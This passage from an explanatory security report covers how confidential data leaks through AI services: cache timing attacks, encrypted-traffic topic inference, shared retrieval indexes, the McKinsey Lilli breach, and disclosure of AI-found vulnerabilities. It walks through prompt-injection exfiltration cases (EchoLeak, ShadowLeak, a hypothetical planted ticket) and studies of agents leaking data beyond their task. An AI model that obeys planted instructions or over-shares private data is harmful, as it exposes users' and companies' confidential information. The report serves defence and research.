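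Wu and colleagues recovered all or part of a prompt in 95% of cases when they knew nothing about it in advance. When they knew the fixed wording of a form, they recovered all or part of what the user had filled in 99% of the time. In one such case, they learned a user's gender, age, weight and height with only 60 requests. They also tested 180 irregularly written prompts from an online marketplace with no prior knowledge, and recovered 56 completely, 102 partly and 22 not at all.

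Unpredictable text was much harder to recover. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with some background knowledge. A randomly generated access key would presumably be harder still, because no language model can predict its next token. Ordinary source code is more predictable, so the invented bank's payment module would be easier to recover than the password beside it.

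The test server's single GPU ran short of memory as simulated traffic grew. With more than 200 users, the server discarded cached text sooner and the researchers recovered shorter prompts. They did not test a public cloud, where an attacker's request may go to a different machine from the victim's.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested commercial services in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account, then timed the responses to prompts from another account that shared the first 95%. They compared these times with those for entirely new prompts. They counted a difference as caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests, and used a stricter threshold where they ran several tests.

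Researchers detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), one customer's prompts could speed up responses to another's. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected a model that turns text into numbers for search. The researchers did not find it in the OpenAI chat model they tested.

Gu and colleagues could not read other people's prompts in practice, because they could not reliably detect whether one more token matched, and a single wrong token would make every later guess fail. Repeating a measurement did not help, because the first attempt cached the guess itself. So in 2024 a customer of several commercial services could probably have checked whether someone else had sent a particular long document, but recovering an unknown prompt has worked only on test servers.

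### How providers now separate their caches

At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the problem, and OpenAI fixed its affected model before the audit appeared. The audit does not list the five, so a customer of a smaller service has to ask the provider whether it made changes. Three large providers publish their caching rules, including Anthropic in *Prompt caching*.

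| Service | Who can reuse a cached prompt | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | The same organisation, within one processing region | At least 30 minutes by default on recent models, and at most 24 hours |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | The same Azure subscription | Up to an hour after last use, or up to 24 hours with extended retention |
| Claude on Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry | The same workspace, a subdivision of an organisation | At least 5 minutes, or 1 hour if the customer chooses |
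| Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | The same organisation | At least 5 minutes, or 1 hour if the customer chooses |

These rules stop one company from probing another's prompts, but people inside the same organisation may still be able to probe each other's. They don't need to time the responses, because OpenAI and Anthropic report how many tokens of each request came from the cache. If the invented bank gave its outside supplier an account in the bank's own organisation on Bedrock, a separate workspace would not separate their caches, so the bank would need to put the supplier in a separate organisation.

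A company that builds a product on OpenAI's API faces the same problem with its own customers, since their requests all come from one organisation. OpenAI lets the company attach a different cache key for each customer, which helps prevent such probing. OpenAI's recent models also save the cache only at certain points, such as the end of a message. An attacker would then have to guess everything up to the next save point at once, which should make token-by-token recovery much harder.

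Separating users' caches loses some of the benefit of caching, and researchers disagree about how much. Gu and colleagues expected a cache for each user to keep most of the benefit, because different people seldom send prompts with long identical beginnings. *CachePrune* (2026) warns that limiting sharing in this way drastically reduces reuse. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that reuse between users was 25% and 63% in two collections of prompts, compared with 7% and 0% within one user's session. Full separation delayed the first token by 2% to 9% on a model with 13 billion weights and by 8% to 39% on one with 70 billion.

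How much separate caches reduce reuse probably depends on the work. Many people may each send the same template once, and they benefit from reuse only if they share a cache. A coding agent resends its own history at every step, so it can reuse a lot of cached text without sharing a cache. For the invented bank, separate caches should therefore reduce reuse only slightly.

Providers also store hashes, short fingerprints of cached text that let the server find a match quickly. For Claude models on its cloud, Google classifies these hashes as "Service Data" under its privacy notice, not as the "Customer Data" that its data processing addendum covers. Someone who has a hash and knows how the provider computed it could check a guess at the prompt, even though the hash doesn't contain the prompt itself.

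### Leaks from a company's own model server

The invented bank could run an open-weight model on its own server so that no code goes to a provider. It would then have to keep its users' data separate itself. Ibrahim and colleagues tested three popular programs for running models, llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. They put a unique random identifier in each prompt so they could recognise it wherever it appeared.

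The most serious flaw was in llama.cpp. If the operator had switched on optional conversation saving, the program checked that a client had a valid key, but not that the saved conversation belonged to that client. One client could restore another's conversation in all 200 trials. When asked to continue the conversation, the models repeated the other client's secret in 126 of those trials. Gemma and Qwen did so every time, Nemotron half the time, and Phi-4 once in 50 trials.

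Ibrahim and colleagues also found that every cached response started sooner than every uncached one, on all four models. The result was the same over an internet connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds. In simulations, random delays typical of home broadband did not hide the difference, although severe congestion partly did.

Old prompts also stayed in the server's memory. After 12 clients had used a server in turn, the researchers could recover text from 11 of them. Clearing selected parts of memory removed 69% of the recoverable text, but some from the same 11 clients remained. An attacker would need access to the memory itself, for example through another program running under the same user account, so this is less dangerous than the flaw in llama.cpp. By default, LM Studio also wrote prompts to a plain-text log, where they were still readable days later. Turning off one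 setting stopped this, and the researchers found no such copies with Ollama.

The team tested only its own servers, running particular versions of the software. It reported the flaws to the software's developers, so later versions may behave differently. A search on 4 July 2026 found 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone on the internet could reach, but the team did not try to read anything from them. The safest arrangement for the invented bank is a separate server that only the few people allowed to see the 40 flaws can use, with no access for the supplier or the other developers.

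### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who can watch the network between a customer and a provider can learn something even from encrypted messages. Encryption hides what a message contains, but usually not its length:

encrypted size = original size + a constant

Many services send an answer piece by piece so that the user can start reading immediately. If each packet contains one token, the packet's size reveals the token's length. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which Weiss and colleagues trained a model to guess text from these lengths. They reconstructed 29% of the responses in traffic from commercial assistants and identified the topic of 55%.

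Sending several tokens together makes this harder, but the pattern of sizes and pauses can still reveal the topic. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested 28 models from major providers. The researchers mixed 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the target topic from packet sizes and timings alone, then tested them on wordings left out of the training data.

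The best classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly on 17 of the 28 models, scoring more than 98% on a measure that combines precision with the share of target conversations found. It scored lower on Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), perhaps because these models send more tokens at a time.

In real traffic, few conversations would concern the target topic, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated what would happen with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. For 17 models, they projected that a spy could find 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms.

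That projection is uncertain because the experiment had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions. Even if none of them caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900, which would mean at least a dozen false alarms for every correct identification. The experiment clearly shows that traffic reveals the topic, but not how well this would work for mass surveillance.

In tests, adding random padding, sending tokens in groups and inserting extra packets each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. When Microsoft disclosed the attack in November 2025, it said that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft itself had deployed protections. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure added random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral made a similar change.

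The risk to the invented bank is modest. An observer might learn that someone there is asking about a certain subject, but would not get the code or the password. McDonald and Bar Or also tested single questions, whereas a coding agent's sessions are long and cover many subjects. An agent that works unattended doesn't need to stream its answers, so the bank could request each one in a single piece. An observer would then see only the total size of each answer and how long it took.

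## Leaks through document search and AI agents

A company can let a model use its documents without training it on them. In retrieval, a system looks up documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. The system needs an index of everything it might look up and a way to control which parts each person may see. An AI agent adds to the risk of a leak because it can also send what it finds to somebody else.

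### How documents lose their access rights

To build the index, a program splits each document into short chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so chunks about similar subjects get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the system computes a vector for the question, finds the chunks with the closest vectors and puts their text into the prompt.

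The vectors need as much protection as the documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers recovered most of a text from its vector alone. It also notes that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication.

Suppose the invented bank and its supplier put their documents into one index so that both can ask questions about the payment software.

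1. Each company keeps its documents in its own system, which records who may open each one.
2. An indexing program logs in to both systems with accounts that can read everything, and copies the documents.
3. The program splits the copies into chunks and stores them with their vectors. Unless someone has set it up to copy the access rights too, it leaves them behind.
4. An engineer at the supplier asks why transfers sometimes fail. The index returns the closest chunks, including part of the bank's list of 40 flaws.
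5. The model uses these chunks in its answer, because nothing in the prompt shows that the engineer has no right to see them.

Copying the access rights in step 3 would help only if the index kept them up to date, because the bank may later withdraw someone's access in the original system.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured how often a shared index leaks. They gave three made-up departments 100 documents each, on partly overlapping subjects, and sent 300 questions from one department about another's documents. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the questions returned at least one chunk that the user had no right to see. Adding the check reduced this to zero. Ordinary users would trigger fewer leaks, since every test question targeted another department's documents, but the result shows that relevance ranking alone gives no protection.

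The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer. The check works best during the search. If the system discards forbidden results only after searching, other tenants' documents can crowd out the user's own. When Arceo and Narsing tested this, the system found 100% of the right documents in an index of 100 chunks, but only 0.2% in one of 50,000. The check has to run on a server that the user doesn't control, because a tampered program on the user's machine could skip it.

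Checking the user's access rights may still not prevent a leak. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers an assistant that drafts replies to emails. The user may be allowed to read the documents the assistant looks up, but the reply goes to the sender of the original email, who may not be.

### The McKinsey exposure

A permission check in the search program does not help if someone can open the database behind it. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall's AI agent opened the database behind Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant. Lilli answered consultants' questions using decades of the firm's research. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that McKinsey had turned all of this research into vectors, and that Lilli searched by meaning and by keyword, then filtered the results for relevance.

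CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the agent found public documentation for more than 200 API endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of these saved users' search queries to the database. It handled the queries themselves safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into a database command, so the agent could add its own commands. This is SQL injection, one of the oldest kinds of software flaw. The agent used the database's error messages to improve its commands, and after 15 rounds it was receiving live data.

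Besides the chats and files, the agent could read 3.68 million document chunks, stored with the locations of the original files. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that the attack used $20 of AI tokens and that a widely used security scanner missed the flaw when he tried it.

The agent could also have changed the database, which held the instructions controlling Lilli's behavior. An intruder could have edited those instructions so that Lilli included confidential information in its answers, and consultants might then have copied it into documents for clients. Fixing the original vulnerability would not have reversed such an edit.

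CodeWall warned McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey said that its investigation, supported by an outside forensics company, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. Both accounts can be true, because CodeWall's totals cover everything its agent could have read, and CodeWall says it opened only what it needed to confirm each flaw.

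Some doubt remains about the details because CodeWall sells this kind of testing and, as D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, did not publish the exact commands it used. However, CodeWall's founder says McKinsey's team read and amended the article before publication, which makes gross exaggeration less likely.

D'Angelo regards the case as an ordinary application flaw that happened to reach an AI system, which is a fair description of how the agent got in. But retrieval increased the possible loss, because McKinsey had gathered its research in one place so that Lilli could search it.

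### How planted text makes an agent leak data

An attacker who can't reach a database may be able to get an AI agent to fetch the data. In prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket. The model receives the user's request and the planted text as one sequence of tokens. Training helps it tell instructions from other material but doesn't guarantee that it will.

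A leak of this kind needs three conditions: the agent can reach private data, it reads text that an outsider can write, and it has a way to send data out. Opening a web address is enough to send data, because the address itself can contain the data and the server at the other end records it. Taking away any one of the three conditions prevents the leak. (An attacker with a stolen connector token, as in the Salesloft Drift thefts, can take the data directly and needs no planted text.)

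Developers can easily create all three conditions by accident. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, lets a program connect to several servers at once and offer the model all their tools in a single list (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, *Systematization of Knowledge*, 2025). If an agent already reads company files, a developer who adds a web browser may supply the other two conditions, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

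The best-known early case is EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025) and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explain how it worked.

1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions, worded so that Microsoft's prompt-injection filter did not recognise them.
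2. Copilot retrieved the email along with other material from the company.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot put private data into the address of an image in its answer. It wrote the link in a format that Microsoft's link filter failed to remove.
4. The employee's program loaded the image automatically. The request went through a Microsoft service that the program was set to trust, which passed the data on to the attacker.

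The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers.

ShadowLeak, a similar attack, used an email with hidden text to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to the attacker's web address. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network might not have detected the leak.

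Newer models resist planted instructions better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models in simulated office, banking, chat and travel systems, where one agent assigned work to several others. Each model faced 949 combinations of a task and a planted instruction. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1, 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a model from four months earlier.

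These results don't show that the newest models are safe, because the test used a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can change the wording until something works. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that a large public competition in 2026 produced successful attacks against every leading model it covered. They also cite research that found planted instructions on public web pages.

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who tries often. Planting 50 texts takes very little effort, and if each has a 1.5% chance of working, independently of the others, at least one will work about 53% of the time. The real chance is probably lower because attempts are not fully independent: if one wording fails, similar ones will probably fail too.

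### When agents share too much without an attacker

An agent can also leak data by including more than the task needs. The invented bank's agent might write to the supplier about one flaw and attach the full report. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this is hard to prevent because ordinary software requests particular fields, while an instruction in everyday language doesn't specify which data it requires.

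*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests with no attacker. Each agent could see the contents of a user's apps, and the researchers had listed what its message had to include and leave out. For example, an agent asked to send a colleague the office supplies list might add personal items from the same shopping list. On the requests they attempted, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked information in 14.0% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked information on more than half of the requests.

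Agents in real workplaces probably leak less often than this, because the researchers' search favoured scenarios that had already made other models leak. Goel and Gurevych themselves treat the results as a ranking of the agents. Three simple countermeasures cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and improved the agents' task performance.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined workplace messages more closely, using 125 constructed cases, each with four facts that the recipient needed and four that the agent should have withheld. The nine models tested, most of them now old, disclosed at least one fact that they should have withheld in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate but passed on only 53% of the necessary facts. GPT-5 passed on 93% and disclosed something it should have withheld in 28% of cases. Models that passed on more also tended to leak more, but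 the correlation was modest (about 0.4). In the Goel and Gurevych test, Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81% of scenarios and still leaked least, so a useful agent does not necessarily leak more.

Telling a model to protect private data works better for some models than for others. *ToolMinimize* (2026) measured how often older models included unnecessary private data in their requests to tools. An explicit privacy instruction reduced the rate from 81.5% to 36.0% for GPT-4o, but only from 81.0% to 76.2% for Llama 3.3.

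Splitting work among several agents moves some leaks from the final output to the messages between agents, where they are harder to see. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) recorded 4,979 runs with five older models in health care, finance, law and business. Data that the task did not require appeared in 43.2% of final outputs when one agent did the work and 27.2% when several shared it, but also in 68.8% of the messages between agents. In one health care system, a scheduling agent sent another agent a patient's complete medical record, then produced an appointment confirmation that contained no unnecessary data.

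When one agent sends partner data to another, the data leaks if an unauthorised outside company runs the second agent. A message between a company's own agents is not yet a leak, but it adds another copy of the data to the agent traces.

Longer conversations between agents increase the risk. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents, each with one person's private information, carry out tasks such as negotiating with a landlord, using small and medium-sized open-weight models. The share of inappropriate facts that an agent disclosed rose by up to three times when the conversation lasted six turns instead of one. The shares were small, averaging 4.7% for Qwen3 4B Instruct, which also disclosed the most of the information the tasks required.

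### Defences that track data

A filter that looks for suspicious text can miss new wording, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a different defence, information-flow control, which tracks data as it moves through an agent's work. Ordinary software outside the model can then block a forbidden transfer even if an attack has manipulated the model.

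CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models.

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a short program that sets out every step.
2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps the results from the tools in variables that the planning model never sees.
3. If a step involves reading untrusted text, such as summarising an email, a second model does it. This model has no tools of its own.
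4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether the rules allow that data to go to that destination.

A planted instruction can therefore influence a summary, but can't add a step that sends an email. FIDES, a design from Microsoft researchers, also keeps its rules outside the model. It labels each piece of data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and blocks tool calls that would break a rule about those labels.

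CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, all using CaMeL, to send a coworker a summary of job applicants' details over Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the details to an outside address. The instruction did not change the coordinating agent's plan, but that agent pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sent messages. The messaging agent trusted the whole request, including the planted instruction, and sent the email.

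The researchers fixed this with an extension called multi-CaMeL, which makes agents pass instructions and data separately. Across the five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it independently, and none with multi-CaMeL.

The main objection to these defences is that they stop agents from doing some useful work. In a separate test of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered the share by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by less than one more point. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, so it could not add a step when it found something unexpected.

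That would be a serious limitation for the invented bank's search for flaws. A planning model could write a program that checks every file in turn, but it could not add a new test in response to something odd in one of them. The real loss could also be greater than these figures, because Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's rules about where data may go and tested only the fixed plans. The protection is also incomplete, because planted text can still affect which of the planned steps an agent takes, and the interpreter sometimes fails to detect that one value depends on another.

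Over-sharing needs a different kind of check, because the agent may be doing what the user asked. Shim and colleagues showed that an outsider can easily exploit this without planting instructions. In one attack, they gave an agent a list of true and false private records and asked it to tidy the list up. The agent's refusals to delete certain records revealed which ones were true. A supplier could try the same with a list of suspected flaws. In the study, this attack and two similar ones exposed 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items, even though a detailed prompt told the agent to ask for consent first.

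The paper's own defence, FlowSeal, labels records by owner. A program outside the agent's model then checks everything the agent tries to write or share. To catch reworded data, a separate model that never sees the conversation compares the text with the protected records. FlowSeal kept leakage between 0% and 3.3% and scored 72.4% on ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best other defence. It seems to reduce task performance much less than CaMeL does, but the tests covered different tasks, and FlowSeal does not try to stop prompt injection.

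### A planted instruction in a supplier's ticket

Suppose the example bank's agent can read the list of 40 flaws and use the ticket system the bank shares with its supplier. Twelve of the flaws are in the supplier's part of the software, so the supplier is allowed to know about those but not the other 28. An attacker takes over a supplier employee's account and opens a ticket about failed transfers. The ticket contains hidden instructions for any AI assistant to attach all open security findings to its reply.

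A developer at the bank asks the agent to answer the ticket. The agent reads the hidden text, looks up the list and posts all 40 flaws in the ticket system. Blocking email and web access would not have prevented the leak, because the agent both read the untrusted text and posted the flaws through the ticket system. Checking the developer's access rights would not have prevented it either, because the developer is allowed to read the whole list.

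| Control (invented bank) | Effect on the planted instruction | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| For supplier tickets, the agent may read only what the supplier may read | The agent can find at most 12 flaws | It can't use the bank's other findings to solve the problem |
| The agent fixes its plan before reading the ticket | The agent can't add a search of the flaw list, but planted text may affect the reply if the plan already includes one | It can't follow up on anything unexpected in the ticket |
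| Software checks a label on each flaw before the agent posts a reply | The software blocks the 28 flaws that the supplier may not see | Someone has to label every flaw correctly |
| A person approves each reply | The reviewer stops the leak if they notice the attachment | Replies take longer, and a busy reviewer may miss something |

The labels have to apply to individual flaws. If the software labels the whole list confidential, a reply that draws on it may inherit that label, and the software would then block even a message about a flaw the supplier has to fix.

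None of the access rules or labels protects the other 12 flaws, because the ticket system treats the attacker as the employee whose account they are using. The bank could keep technical details out of tickets and send them to a named engineer at the supplier through another channel. The agent would then need access only to the ticket and the code it concerns, so the bank could deny it access to the flaw list.

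## Unpatched vulnerabilities found by restricted AI models

In 2026, organisations using one restricted AI model found tens of thousands of flaws, compared with the 40 on the invented bank's list, and found them faster than maintainers could repair some of them. Until a patch reaches every machine that needs it, the company that makes the software, anyone who checks the finding, and the provider that ran the model may all have to keep the flaw secret.

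### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 organisations at launch, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. More than 40 others also received access. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), organisations had to meet the company's security requirements to get access.

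In October, Glasswing's members moved to the least restricted of three access levels described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members at that level.

These checks control who can use the model, but a partner's findings can still spread. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without telling anyone. If the flaw is in open-source software, which anyone can read and many companies build into their products, the finder has to tell the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Partners also brought in outside firms to check findings, so those firms had the findings too.

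### How many flaws had no patch

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. Anthropic's own search of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated serious. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some partners, so the real number is probably higher.

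Anthropic has not published how many of these flaws the partners patched, so nobody outside can say how many were secret at any one time. A rough estimate is possible if partners found flaws at a steady rate:

unpatched flaws = flaws found per day × average days to patch

The 129,000 flaws average about 1,100 a day over the 115 days from the launch to the end of July. If patching took two weeks on average, about 15,000 flaws would have been unpatched at any one time. If it took 90 days, about 100,000 would have been. The May update gives two weeks as the average for serious flaws that the model found in open-source software, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched. The flaws were spread over many companies, so a break-in at one partner would not have exposed them all.

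The figures for Anthropic's own search of open-source software are more complete. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave the first public counts, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
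| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Many more flaws had not reached the maintainers. In May, Anthropic was still waiting to report 827 serious flaws that it considered confirmed. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that had gone through this review. Some of the other 4,147 were already known from other reports, so fewer than 4,147 were still secret.

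The delay arises mainly because too few people are available to check and repair what the model finds. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Several maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. The same week, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

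A candidate is only a suspected flaw. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that review. Unreviewed reports can be much less accurate. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service. They accepted six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

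VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also found that attackers had used only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic. That is evidence against the most alarming accounts of the model, but it is little help in judging how dangerous the secret flaws are. An attacker who stole a list of them would know about flaws that most defenders could not yet patch.

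Many flaws become public. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The count can't show what share of the partners' findings had become public, because companies often repair flaws in their own online services without creating a CVE, an entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws.

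### The dispute over secrecy

Partners asked for confidentiality because they feared being exposed and targeted. The fear is reasonable even if no technical details leak, because attackers would know where to look once they learned that a company had hundreds of serious unpatched flaws. Lawmakers and others objected that secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. A small hospital or local bank may run the same software as a Glasswing partner without access to the model or any warning of what it has found.

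At launch, Anthropic expected partners to share information and best practices with each other as far as they could. In May 2026 it also let them share findings outside the programme, but did not require it, so a partner that feared being targeted could still withhold its findings.

The strength of each side's case depends on what a partner would share. Full details of a flaw in a company's own online service are of little use to outsiders, because only the company can repair it. If customers run the software themselves, a warning may let them switch off the affected feature until a patch is ready. Search methods are safer to share than details of flaws, because good instructions for searching code can help a small organisation without revealing a weakness in anybody's product. In May, Anthropic began offering qualifying customers' security teams, on request, the search tools that it and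 its partners had used.

Secrecy also makes Anthropic's results hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier disputed that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models. He objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details, and found it strange that so few of the flaws had patches.

Anthropic partly answers this with a public ledger of hashes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company writes the details of a finding in a file with a fixed format, then publishes only the file's hash, a 128-character fingerprint. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, and guessing the exact file is impractical because it includes a technical description and steps to reproduce the problem. When Anthropic later publishes the file, anyone can recompute the hash, which won't match the original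 if even one character of the file has changed.

The ledger can prove that Anthropic did not rewrite a finding after its fingerprint appeared, but it can't show in advance that the finding is real or serious. It covers findings from Anthropic's search of open-source software, not the partners' 129,000 flaws.

### How outsiders used Mythos Preview

A small group gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported later in April that they had used the access of someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. They guessed the model's online address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models, with help from details in the Mercor breach. Anthropic investigated and said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

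Outsiders used the model in this incident, but the public evidence does not show that they obtained any partner's code or findings, so on that evidence it was not a leak of partner data. Because the model keeps nothing from earlier requests, the group would have needed access to a partner's own files or to stored prompts and answers to get that partner's list of flaws.

Unauthorised use can still put secret flaws at risk, because someone with the model can search open-source software and find the same ones again. Flaws in a partner's private code are harder to find without a copy of the code. This group reportedly wanted to try an unreleased model and had not used it for hacking, but an attacker could use contractors' access to reach the model in the same way.

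### Microsoft's early warnings and the SharePoint attacks

Microsoft has shared details of undisclosed flaws with selected companies since 2008, years before Glasswing. Its Active Protections Program tells security firms about flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the patches. The firms then write rules that detect attacks, so that their customers have some protection on the day the flaw becomes public. The same details would help an attacker prepare.

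In 2012 Microsoft removed the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech from the programme for breaking its confidentiality agreement. A more serious suspicion arose in July 2025, after attacks on SharePoint, the Microsoft software that organisations use to store and share documents internally.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher demonstrates an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin, and Microsoft receives the details |
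| 24 June, 3 July and 7 July | Microsoft warns members of the programme about the flaws |
| 7 July | Attackers make the earliest known attempts to use them |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases patches, which turn out to be incomplete |
| From 18 July | Attackers break into large numbers of SharePoint servers |
| 20 and 21 July | Microsoft releases emergency patches |

The three warning dates come from Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, the part of the security company Trend Micro that ran the contest. He thought a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation. Microsoft blamed the attacks on three groups based in China, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether its warnings had leaked.

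The timing makes a leak plausible but does not prove it. The first attempts came a day before the patches, so the attackers could not have learned of the flaws by studying the patches. But they could have found the flaws independently or obtained the details from someone else who knew about the contest entry.

Microsoft then said in August 2025 that it would stop giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Instead of this working demonstration of an attack, those members would get a written description at the same time as the patch. Chinese rules from 2021 require software makers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours.

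The change reduced how much detail those companies held in secret and how long they held it. It also removed their customers' head start. It applied only to companies in certain countries, so a member elsewhere with poor security could still leak the full details.

### Labels that limit further sharing

When one organisation warns another about a flaw, the recipient needs to know who else may see the warning. Many security teams indicate this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. Version 2.0 has the following labels.

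| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use by the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | Steps for exploiting one flaw, explained to a named engineer at the supplier |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The report on the 12 flaws in the supplier's part of the software |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it | A temporary setting that the supplier may pass on to other banks |
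| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A description of a common coding mistake, for a banking security group |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The notice published after customers have installed the patch |

A label shows an honest recipient how the sender wants the document handled. It doesn't encrypt the document or prevent forwarding, and a sender who wants a legal remedy needs a contract. The bank and its supplier should also agree on whether staff may paste a labelled report into an AI assistant, because pasting it gives the assistant's provider a copy. Someone who would never email the report to another company might not realize that using the assistant also shares it with one.

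### Disclosure deadlines

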